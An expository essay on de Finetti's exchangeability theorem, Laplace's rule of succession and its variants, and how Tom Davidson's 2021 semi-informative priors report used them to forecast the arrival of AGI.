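# De Finetti's theorem, the rule of succession and forecasts of when AGI will arrive

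## What does de Finetti's theorem prove?

De Finetti's theorem, named after the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985), is a result in probability theory about endless series of yes-or-no outcomes, such as the tosses of a single coin. If the order of the outcomes makes no difference to your beliefs, then you must reason as if every toss had the same unknown chance of landing heads. Laplace's rule of succession, which is much older, adds a particular assumption about that chance to turn a record of past successes and failures into a probability for the next attempt. In 2021 Tom Davidson adapted the rule to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. His main evidence was that decades of research had not yet produced AGI.

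De Finetti held that a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who puts the probability of rain at 70% is reporting how strongly they expect rain, and a neighbour with different information may put it at 40% without either of them having misread their evidence. In *On the Probability Concept*, de Finetti (1933) pointed out that everyone, financiers as much as statisticians, makes conjectures like this and acts on them.

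This view conflicts with the ordinary way of talking about chance. A statistician will say that a bent coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, and that tossing the coin will help to estimate it. For de Finetti, the coin has no such property. And if probabilities are opinions, an "unknown probability" would have to be an opinion you don't know you hold. Yet the statistician's method works. De Finetti explained this by starting from beliefs about the tosses, which people can observe, and recovering the unknown chance from those beliefs.

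### Exchangeable trials

The usual model of the coin treats the tosses as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every toss has the same chance of heads and none affects another. As a description of someone's beliefs, this is a very strong assumption, because it rules out learning from past tosses. A person who thinks the tosses are i.i.d. with a chance of one half will still say one half after a hundred heads in a row.

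In a talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna in September 1928, de Finetti required only that all sequences of the same length with the same number of successes be equally probable, regardless of the order in which the successes occur. Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated the talk into English in *A translation of “The characteristic function of a random phenomenon”*. Trials with this property are now called exchangeable. De Finetti called them "equivalent", and according to Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, he later credited the word "exchangeable" to George Pólya on some occasions and to Maurice Fréchet on another.

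De Finetti's examples of exchangeable trials were coin tosses, dice rolls, roulette spins and draws from an urn. He also gave examples of trials that are not exchangeable. A marksman improves with practice and then tires, so hits tend to bunch together. Rainy days come in spells and seasons, and a neighbour shaves at fairly regular intervals.

Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but the reverse does not hold, and a simple device known as the Pólya urn makes the difference visible. Put one red ball and one black ball in an urn. Draw a ball at random, return it together with another of the same colour, and repeat. Here are the three ways of getting two reds and one black in three draws:

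| Order | First draw | Second draw | Third draw | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, red, black | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| red, black, red | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |
| black, red, red | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |

The denominators are the same for every order because the urn holds two balls, then three, then four, whatever colors are drawn. The first red drawn always contributes a 1 to the numerators, the second red a 2, and the first black a 1, wherever they fall in the order, so the products are equal. The same reasoning applies to any number of draws, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a red on the first draw raises the probability of red on the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

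Now consider a quite different experiment. Someone picks a number *t* between 0 and 1, with no part of the range more likely than any other, makes a coin whose chance of heads is *t*, and tosses it three times. For a given *t*, the probability of heads, heads, tails in that order is t²(1 − t). Averaged over all the values *t* might have taken, it is

∫₀¹ t²(1 − t) dt = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

This is the same as the urn's figure, and the two match for every sequence of any length. Somebody who heard only the results could not tell whether they came from the urn or the coin. But the urn has no fixed chance, because its contents change with every draw. De Finetti's theorem generalises this match to all infinitely exchangeable sequences.

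### The theorem and its proof

Let X₁, X₂, … be an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, with 1 standing for success, and suppose it is infinitely exchangeable, meaning exchangeable at every length. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every *n* and every particular sequence of *n* outcomes containing *s* successes,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(t).

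The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if the trials are i.i.d. with chance *t*. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of *t*, weighted by μ. Mathematicians call μ the mixing distribution and the whole sequence a mixture of i.i.d. sequences; in Bayesian statistics, μ is the prior. The converse, that every such mixture is exchangeable, is easy to prove because the formula depends only on *n* and *s*, not on the order of the results. For the urn, μ is uniform from 0 to 1, and for someone certain that the coin is fair, μ puts all its weight on one half.

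μ has a meaning in terms of observable outcomes, because it is the limiting distribution of the success frequency. For example, as *n* grows, the believer's probability that fewer than 30% of the first *n* trials succeed converges to the weight that μ puts on values of *t* below 0.3, provided that μ puts no weight on exactly 0.3.

The standard proof needs little more than urns. Cifarelli and Regazzini trace it to Aleksandr Khinchin in 1932, de Finetti's original argument having gone by way of Fourier analysis; McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* works through it line by line. Begin with the first *n* trials, but look well past them to the first *N*, and suppose that *M* of those *N* are successes. By exchangeability, every arrangement of the *M* successes among the *N* places is equally likely. The first *n* outcomes therefore behave exactly like *n* draws without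 replacement from an urn of *N* balls, *M* of which stand for success. The probability of a particular sequence with *s* successes is then

[M(M − 1)⋯(M − s + 1)] × [(N − M)(N − M − 1)⋯(N − M − n + s + 1)] ÷ [N(N − 1)⋯(N − n + 1)].

Nobody knows *M* in advance, so we average this over the believer's probabilities for *M*. The result is exact whenever *N* is at least *n*.

Next, *N* grows while *n* stays fixed. In a large urn, replacing the balls after each draw barely changes the probabilities. For example, if half the balls stand for success, the probability of drawing success, success, failure without replacement is 0.139 with ten balls and 0.1251 with a thousand. With replacement it is 0.125. In the limit, the long fraction above becomes tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ, where *t* is the proportion M/N. The proof also needs a limit for the believer's distribution for that proportion. By Helly's theorem, any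 sequence of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 contains a subsequence that converges, and μ is the limit of that subsequence.

The probabilities of unbroken runs of successes show that μ is unique. The probability that all *n* trials succeed is ∫ tⁿ dμ(t), the average of *tⁿ*, and the averages for every *n* together determine a distribution on a bounded range. So a person's probabilities for one success, two in a row, three in a row and so on determine all their other probabilities for the series. In the Pólya urn those probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and only the uniform distribution has those averages.

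The argument never assumes that the coin has an objective chance of landing heads. The believer can calculate as if there were an unknown *t* solely from their opinions about tosses. Being unsure of the "chance" just means being unsure how often heads would come up in the long run. This is why many have taken the theorem as a powerful justification of the subjective view in Bayesian statistics, as *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) notes. The theorem is compatible with objective chances, but it removes one of the better arguments for them, that statistics could not do without them.

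It also explains how someone with subjective probabilities can learn from frequencies. De Finetti showed in Bologna that exchangeable beliefs stay the same after a new outcome only if they put all the weight on a single value of *t*. Anyone less certain must revise their beliefs, and as the number of trials grows, the probability they give to the next success moves towards the observed frequency, provided that μ put some weight near that frequency to begin with.

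De Finetti published a longer version of the Bologna paper in 1930, and the congress proceedings followed in 1932. Jules Haag had discussed infinite exchangeable sequences shortly before him but did not rigorously derive the general formula. De Finetti first set out the mathematics and the philosophy together in *La prévision*, in 1937.

### Series that come to an end

The series must be endless because the theorem's conclusion can fail for a finite one. Suppose one of two sealed boxes contains a prize, and you have no idea which. Opening them makes two trials, exactly one of which succeeds. Success-failure and failure-success each have probability 1/2, so the trials are exchangeable. If they were a mixture, the probability of two successes would be the average of *t*². That probability is zero, so all of μ's weight would have to sit at *t* = 0. The probability of two failures is also zero,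 so all the weight would likewise have to sit at *t* = 1. Both can't be true, so the trials are not a mixture.

Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, explain that in a mixture, the covariance between any two trials equals the variance of the hidden chance, which is never negative. One success can therefore raise the probability of another or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. The boxes can't be described by a mixture because finding the prize in the first rules it out in the second. A success also lowers the probability of another, though less sharply, whenever people draw from a limited stock without replacement.

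The two boxes cannot be extended to even a third exchangeable trial, an example given by Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan in *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors*. Among three yes-or-no outcomes at least two must match, but exchangeability would require every pair to differ, as the first two do. A weaker negative correlation allows a longer series, but still a limited one. At a correlation of −0.01, the series can have at most about a hundred trials.

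Letting μ take negative values saves the formula. For the two boxes, Kerns and Székely get the right probabilities by putting a weight of −1/2 on *t* = 0, −1/2 on *t* = 1, and 2 on *t* = 1/2. They prove that a repair of this kind always exists. It seems to me a poor substitute for de Finetti's purposes, because nobody can hold a belief to degree −1/2, and Janson and colleagues list three different sets of weights that work for the same two trials.

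A better reply is that long finite series are nearly mixtures. Suppose the trials you care about are the first *k* of a longer exchangeable series of *n*, each with *c* possible outcomes. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved that the distribution of those *k* trials lies within a distance of 2ck/n of some mixture of i.i.d. sequences. The distance is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For yes-or-no outcomes, *c* is 2 and the bound is 4k/n. If there is no limit on the number of possible outcomes, the bound becomes k(k − 1)/n. Their main tool was the comparison used in the proof above, between drawing with and without replacement. They also showed by example that neither rate can be improved.

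If your 50 trials could belong to an exchangeable series of 10,000, treating them as a mixture misstates the probability of any event by at most one percentage point. If the series could reach only 100, the bound is 2, the greatest distance possible, so it guarantees nothing. In practice, the bound is useful only if the series could have gone on much longer in the same way. Nobody has to run the extra trials, because de Finetti's definition required only a phenomenon of which any number of trials "can at least be conceived".

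### Other kinds of symmetry

De Finetti extended the theorem from yes-or-no outcomes to numerical ones in three short notes of 1933. In 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended it to a very broad class of outcomes (technically, values in any compact Hausdorff space). The mixture then runs over entire probability distributions instead of over a single number *t*. Some restriction on the outcomes is still needed, as Lester Dubins and David Freedman showed in 1979 with a counterexample to the fully general case. Persi Diaconis has complained that, in practice, most people find it hard to express a meaningful prior over so large a space, and much later work looks for further symmetries that reduce the problem to a few parameters.

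Other extensions weaken the symmetry. At a colloquium in Geneva in 1937, de Finetti proposed partial exchangeability, which applies to trials of several kinds. A doctor testing a drug might think the order of patients is irrelevant among the men and among the women, but not consider a man and a woman interchangeable. Each group then has its own unknown chance, and the prior covers the two chances jointly, so results among the men can still change what the doctor expects for the women.

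Plain exchangeability doesn't suit daily rain, because three wet days followed by three dry ones is a more plausible sequence than strict alternation, though both contain the same number of wet days. But someone might think that the probability of a sequence depends only on the first day's weather and the number of each kind of change (wet to dry, dry to dry and so on), which is called Markov exchangeability. Diaconis and Freedman showed that if such a process is also certain to keep returning to its starting state, it must be a mixture of Markov chains, in which the next outcome depends only on the present one. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, proved an approximate version for finite stretches of stationary sequences. So a similar analysis may still be possible when plain exchangeability fails, provided one can say which symmetry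 remains.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a prior exists but doesn't help in choosing it. If the Pólya urn starts with one red ball and nine black ones, the draws are still exchangeable, but the probability of red on the first draw is 1/10 instead of 1/2, and the mixing distribution is weighted heavily towards low values of *t*. Two people can agree that a series is exchangeable, reason correctly, and still disagree widely about the next trial. Enough data will usually bring their predictions close together, but if the record is short or very lopsided, the predictions may depend heavily on the prior. De Finetti was already irritated in 1928 by writers who forgot this. He described the best-known formula for predicting the next trial, which assumes the even spread, as "frequently used (and even abused)".

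Exchangeability is also a judgement that somebody has to make before the theorem applies. De Finetti's practical test was to ask whether you would attribute a regularity in the order of the outcomes to luck, or to some circumstance that would probably produce the same order again in another series. With coins the answer is luck. With the marksman it is practice and fatigue. A record of both hits and misses can count against exchangeability, as when the misses all come early and the hits all come late. But a record of only misses is the same in every order, so its order can't provide such evidence. Someone who has watched a beginner miss forty times has to use what they know about beginners and shooting to decide whether the forty-first shot is any different from the first.

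## How does a run of failures become a probability of success?

De Finetti thought people abused the rule of succession, a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the rule puts the probability that the next trial succeeds at (s + 1)/(n + 2).

The best-known example is the sunrise. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1814) dated the start of history to 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, ago and assumed the sun had risen every day since. When all n trials have succeeded, the rule gives the next trial a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success, so Laplace put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one.

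People have mocked this calculation ever since, usually without quoting the sentence that follows it. Laplace added that the number is "incomparably greater" for anyone who knows what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now interrupt it. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) shows that he was joining an old argument. David Hume had written in 1739 that it would be ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise only probable. Richard Price replied by imagining a person newly arrived in the world, who sees the sun set for the first time and has no idea whether it will come back. Laplace's odds suit that newcomer, whose only evidence is the repetition.

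### Deriving the rule

Laplace introduced the idea with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. The urn therefore holds either one white ball or two. Two white draws have a probability of 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so if the two cases were equally likely at first, their probabilities are now 1/5 and 4/5. The probability that a third draw is white is then 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10.

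The rule of succession applies the same reasoning to every possible chance of success from 0 to 1. Laplace took all of them to be equally likely at the start, which in de Finetti's terms means a uniform mixing distribution. The probability that the next trial succeeds is then

∫₀¹ tˢ⁺¹(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ dt ÷ ∫₀¹ tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ dt.

For whole numbers *a* and *b*, the integral of tᵃ(1 − t)ᵇ from 0 to 1 is a!b!/(a + b + 1)!. Putting this in above and below gives

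[(s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!] = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

The Pólya urn follows this rule exactly, because after *s* reds in *n* draws it holds *s* + 1 reds among *n* + 2 balls. Its two starting balls act like one success and one failure seen before the trials began, which forecasters often call virtual observations.

With Laplace's prior, the same integral gives every possible number of successes in *n* trials the same probability, 1/(n + 1). Over ten tosses, no heads and five heads each have probability 1/11. Exchangeability alone does not require this. Someone certain that the coin is fair also has exchangeable beliefs, but would give five heads a probability of 25% and no heads 0.1%.

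In 1937 de Finetti published a version of the rule that needs only exchangeability. Zabell gives it in a form that rearranges to

(s + 1) ÷ [(s + 1) + (n − s + 1)q].

Here *q* is the probability you gave, before the first trial, to getting exactly *s* successes in *n* + 1 trials, divided by the probability you gave to getting exactly *s* + 1. Laplace's prior makes *q* equal to 1. Suppose that nine trials have all failed. If you began by thinking that ten trials were as likely to bring no successes as exactly one, the tenth has a 1/11 chance of success. If you began by thinking that no successes was ten times as likely as exactly one, the same nine failures leave the tenth with a 1/101 chance.

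### Events that have never happened

After *n* failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. This is the hazard, the probability that the event happens on the next trial given that it has not happened yet. To find the chance that the next *m* trials also fail, multiply the chances of failure one after another, remembering that each new failure lowers the hazard a little:

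(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × ⋯ × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

This probability equals one half when *m* is n + 1, so the median further wait is about as long as the wait so far. After 50 failures, there is an even chance that the next 51 trials will all fail, and a one in ten chance that the next 459 will. The average wait is infinite because the probability of still waiting falls too slowly as *m* grows.

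### Starting from a different prior

The uniform prior belongs to a larger family, the beta distributions, which are nearly as easy to use. A beta prior with *v* virtual successes and *w* virtual failures has a density proportional to tᵛ⁻¹(1 − t)ʷ⁻¹, and it gives the next trial a (v + s)/(v + w + n) chance of success. Before any trials this is v/(v + w), the first-trial probability. If we write that probability as 1/N, then v + w equals vN, and the hazard after *n* failures is

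v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, prefers this form because it separates two judgements. *N* expresses how hard success looked at the outset, and *v* controls how fast failures change that opinion. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the hazard falls as follows:

| Virtual successes | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
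| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

Someone who chooses 0.1 thinks the task is either fairly easy or nearly impossible, so a run of failures quickly suggests that it is nearly impossible. Someone who chooses 10 is already confident that the chance of success is close to 1/100, so failures change their estimate very little.

A low first-trial probability also makes failure less informative, because failure was already expected. Davidson imagines arriving in an unfamiliar country and seeing no rain for ten days. With one virtual success, a traveller who first put the daily chance of rain at 1/2 lowers it to 1/12, while one who started at 1/50 lowers it only to 1/60.

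Laplace's uniform prior has *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. The main alternative is the Jeffreys prior, named after the British scientist Harold Jeffreys, which has *N* = 2 and *v* = 0.5 and puts more weight near 0 and 1. After 50 failures the uniform prior gives a hazard of 1/52, nearly twice the 1/102 given by the Jeffreys prior, even though both are meant to express ignorance.

Medical statisticians meet the same difficulty when a treatment has produced no serious side effects. Their "rule of three" puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the risk after *n* patients without one, or 3% after a hundred. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that the uniform prior agrees with this limit but most other common ignorance priors do not. The Jeffreys prior puts the limit for a hundred patients at about 1.9%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator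 Problems* argues from such conflicts that statisticians should use whatever else they know precisely when a record contains no events.

### An even chance on the first trial

Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives success a probability of 1/2. This is far too high for an ambitious project, and the rule's cumulative probability of success over several trials is even less plausible. Davidson calculates that with one trial a year, the rule gives such a project a 91% chance of succeeding within its first ten years. The Jeffreys prior gives 82%.

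The 1/2 comes from sorting the outcomes into two classes and treating the classes alike. If you sort the rolls of a die into "six" and "not six", the rule gives the first roll an even chance of a six. Laplace's version for more than two outcomes, applied to the six faces, gives a chance of 1/6. John Maynard Keynes made fun of this kind of reasoning by asking whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true.

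Davidson later generalized the complaint, arguing that Laplace's rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. The rule leaves out everything people knew when the count began, and that knowledge is usually a reason to expect a long wait. If the count starts when two countries first had nuclear weapons, the rule gives a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950. It would also have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

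Later evidence reduces the error but can take a very long time to remove it. After 19 years without a collapse, Laplace's rule still gives the Gherkin a 1/21 chance of falling down in the next year. If an engineer had put the first-year risk at 1/10,000, the hazard formula with one virtual success would give 1/10,019. The gap is much smaller for nuclear war. After 73 years without one, Laplace's rule gives 1/75 for the following year, while the hazard formula with a first-year probability of 1/50 gives 1/123.

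Davidson proposes choosing the first-trial probability from comparable cases, or from common sense if there are none. For nuclear war, one could look at how often the two strongest powers of the day have gone to all-out war. That involves some messy judgements, but a rough figure is better than one we know to be far too high. The rule would, however, underestimate the probability of an event that was more likely than not on its first trial, but people seldom use it for such events. Davidson still thinks the rule is reasonable when the long run so far is the main evidence, as when estimating how much longer Christianity will last after 2,000 years.

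### Years, months and decades

Unlike a series of coin tosses, a stretch of time has no natural division into trials. Davidson shows that the choice of trial length can matter a lot at the start of a project. The chance of success within ten years is 83% if each trial lasts two years, 91% if it lasts one year and 99% if it lasts a month.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows how the forecast depends on the length of a trial, using the example of two seismologists whose region has had no earthquakes for a decade. Ada counts the decade as one trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of passing without an earthquake. Byron counts it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because they began with different priors. Before seeing any data, Ada gave a decade without earthquakes a probability of 1/2, while Byron's uniform prior over the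 yearly chance of an earthquake gave it only 1/11.

When the record of failures is long, the length of each trial barely affects the forecast. After 60 years without success, the chance of success in the next ten years is 13.9% with two-year trials, 14.1% with yearly trials and 14.3% with monthly ones.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence altogether by doing without trials. If an event has not happened in a period *T*, they put the chance that it will not happen in a further period *t* at

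1/(1 + t/T).

Only the ratio of the two periods matters, so any unit of time gives the same answer. One way to reach the formula is to divide *T* into *K* equal trials and apply Laplace's rule, which gives (K + 1)/(K + 1 + Kt/T). This approaches the formula as *K* grows and the trials get shorter. Another way starts from an unknown rate of events per unit of time, with a prior that has the same form whatever the unit. That prior has infinite total weight, which remains infinite after a record with no events, so this method adds one virtual success. Ada and Byron would now both give the next decade a 1/2 chance of passing without an earthquake.

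Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the new formula does not correct excessive optimism. Very early in a record, it increases it. One day after the Gherkin opened, the formula would have given a 50% chance that the building would collapse by the end of the next day. They warn against using it when the record is much shorter than the period in question, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

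Davidson's remedy for the first-trial probability also deals with the choice between yearly and monthly trials. Suppose you think a project has a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years. With one virtual success, that means a first-trial probability of 1/181 for yearly trials or 1/2161 for monthly ones. Either way, the chance of success within 40 years is 18%, because your initial estimate was for a length of time rather than a single trial.

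### The probability of "never"

Laplace's rule makes eventual success certain, however many failures you have seen. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next *m* attempts all fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which falls towards zero as *m* grows. The same reasoning makes it certain that the sun will fail to rise some morning. Zabell calculates that after Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises, the rule gives only a 56% chance that the sun will rise every day for another 4,000 years.

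Some of Laplace's followers accepted this, including the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who argued that no finite experience could give any probability to a pattern lasting for ever. A uniform prior gives zero probability to any single value of *t*, including exactly 0, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Every beta prior has the same defect. Zabell points out that giving "never" no weight is not neutral, because it means being certain from the beginning that the event will happen.

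In 1919 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed reserving some probability for the possibilities that the chance of success is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane turned the idea into a formula in 1932, and *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) corrects a slip in it and works out the consequences. Suppose we give "never", a chance of exactly 0, a probability of 1/2 and spread the other half evenly over the possible chances. If "never" is true, *n* failures in a row are certain. Otherwise they have a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). The failures therefore multiply the odds on "never" by *n* + 1, and its probability rises to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten failures that is 11/12. The chance that the next eleven trials also fail is then 23/24, compared with 1/2 under Laplace's rule, and the chance that the next trial succeeds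 is 1/144 instead of 1/12.

How fast failures raise the probability of "never" depends on how likely the rest of the prior made an early success. Suppose you give "never" 10% and spread the other 90% evenly over per-trial chances of success from 0 to 1. Fifty failures then raise "never" to 85%, mainly because the uniform prior made an early success very likely. If the other 90% instead has a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success, the same fifty failures raise "never" only to 14%.

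## How did Davidson's 2021 report forecast AGI?

Davidson applied these formulas to a hypothetical person who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year, someone tells this person how much research people are doing on AI, how much computing power they use, and that they have not yet built AGI. The person hears nothing else about the field. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by a given year.

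In isolation, you don't know most of what people argue about, including what current systems can do, how fast they are improving and what experts predict. You can still use what you know about how other technologies came about. Davidson makes one exception and lets you know that AI will become a serious field with AGI as a central aim, because in 1956 it might have been a passing fad. He meant the answer as a starting point that people could adjust for everything it leaves out.

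The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published the report to inform its work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had written in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, so Davidson focused on the probability of AGI by the end of 2036.

The probabilities in the report are reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. Yet the model gives every trial the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and it is hard to say what that chance could be. De Finetti's theorem would make sense of this chance for anyone who considers the yearly outcomes infinitely exchangeable. Davidson mentions neither de Finetti nor exchangeability, so this link is a reconstruction. He comes closest in a footnote, where he explains that someone with a beta prior will reason as if the chance of success had been drawn at random. He chose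 beta priors because they are easy to update.

### Laplace's rule applied to AGI

With one trial a year from 1956, AI research had failed 64 times by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives 2021 a 1/66 chance of success. The chance that all sixteen years to the end of 2036 also fail is 65/81, so the chance of AGI by then is

1 − 65/81 = 19.8%,

or about 20%. (The product that Davidson prints has a seventeenth factor, which makes no difference after rounding.)

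People had reasoned like this before. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* describes an informal version based only on about sixty years of effort that had not produced AGI. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) argued for a Pareto distribution, partly on the basis of Laplace's rule. Their favoured distribution is the limit of the rule as the trials get shorter, so it matches the formula that Sevilla and Erdil later proposed. They used it to forecast when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained, which they compared to an aircraft starting to taxi towards the runway, rather than when AGI would arrive. MIRI's *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, says that this skewed distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed one with the same median would.

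Davidson objects that this distribution is far too optimistic early on, because after one year of failure it implies a 50% chance that AGI arrives in the next. Issawiki partly defends the simpler reasoning, arguing that someone who had never seen a building could reasonably use it to guess how long one would stand. But the person in Davidson's story is better informed, having seen many other technologies take decades.

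### The four inputs

A semi-informative prior, as Davidson calls his alternative, replaces Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs.

| Input | What it sets | Plain Laplace calculation | Davidson's central choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | How hard AGI looked at the outset | 1/2 | 1/300 per calendar year |
| Virtual successes | How slowly failures lower the hazard | 1 | 1 |
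| Regime start-time | The date from which failures count | 1956 | Mostly 1956 |
| Trial definition | What counts as one attempt | A calendar year | A mixture of years, research and computing power |

Changing only the first-trial probability to 1/300 brings the hazard for 2021 down to 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 becomes

1 − 363/379 = 4.2%.

Almost all of the fall from 20% comes from the lower starting point. With the same prior and no failures, the chance of success in sixteen years would be 5.1%, so 64 years of failure lower it by less than one percentage point.

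### Where 1/300 comes from

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson looked at four reference classes, which are groups of past or possible developments that resemble AGI in some way.

Davidson thinks the most informative reference class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and concludes that nobody should give AI research a very low chance of achieving a central aim within a century. A first-trial probability of 1/3000 implies a chance of about 3%, which he treats as a minimum. His conservative estimate is 25% within a century, which corresponds to 1/300, and his optimistic one is 50% within fifty years, which corresponds to 1/50. The list leaves out projects that failed, which Davidson tried to allow for in his conservative estimate. AGI may also be more ambitious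 than the technologies on the list.

The same argument could apply to other technologies now under development, and it would be suspicious if it predicted many breakthroughs. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and that the expected number to arrive within ten years is below 0.5. From this he derives an upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. This limit follows if each project has already failed for about a century, because a first-trial probability of 1/100 has by then fallen to a hazard of 1/200. Expecting fewer than 0.25 arrivals lowers the limit to 1/300. Davidson puts very little trust in either limit.

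AGI might also transform work and society, as few technologies have. Davidson assumes that history contains two such transformations and that their probability in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI must be less likely than a transformation of any kind, which gives an upper limit of 1/130. He finds this somewhat informative, but there may be no precedent for AGI's impact.

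The best data concern notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson considers this the least informative class because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. He chose these classes because he could extract numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead cheaply into gold, but he was unsure what numbers those would give.

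Davidson does not use a formula to get his preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100 from the four classes. The upper end matches one of the limits, but the only minimum he derives is 1/3000, so he chose the lower end by judgement. He also chose 1/300 within the range by judgement, and he adds that the right figure may be higher.

### Which inputs matter most

Davidson first changed one input of the plain Laplace calculation at a time. Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/10,000 reduced the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to about 0.1%. No other change brought it below 7%. Some choices of start date or trial definition raised it to as much as 71%, but he distrusts those results because they keep the first-trial probability of 1/2.

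With more plausible first-trial probabilities, the other inputs matter much less. These are his results for calendar-year trials:

| Assumptions | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in 1956, one virtual success | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Half a virtual success | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Start in 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Start in 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Start in 5000 BC, weighted by technological progress | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |

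Each start date has a rationale. Computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable around 2000, and philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols around 1650. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since society began. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would reduce the forecast to about 0.2%, but technology advanced far less in an ancient year than in a modern one. When Davidson weighted the years by growth in French income per person, all the years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years.

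In the top row, the forecast is six times as high with a first-trial probability of 1/100 as with 1/1000. In the 1/300 column, the highest figure is about twice the lowest. When the first-trial probability is low, the other inputs have little effect, because they only change how far past failures lower the forecast.

### Counting research instead of years

Calendar-year trials treat a year in which ten people worked on AI like a year in which thousands did. Davidson's second trial definition is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He derives it from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

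dA/dt = δLAᵠ.

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new work. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by Aᵠ and integrating over time gives

A = kRᵐ, with m = 1/(1 − φ),

where *R* is the total number of researcher-years and *k* is another constant. So every 1% increase in research raises the level of technology by the same percentage. If φ is 1/2, for example, *m* is 2 and the increase is 2.01%.

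The derivation requires φ to be less than 1. Otherwise, the growing number of researchers in the twentieth century should have made technology improve at an ever faster percentage rate, and it did not. The derivation also requires each 1% increase in *A* to have the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Davidson rejects giving equal chances to equal absolute increases because that would concentrate nearly all the probability in a range of total effort spanning one or two factors of ten, and he is much less certain than that about how much effort AGI requires.

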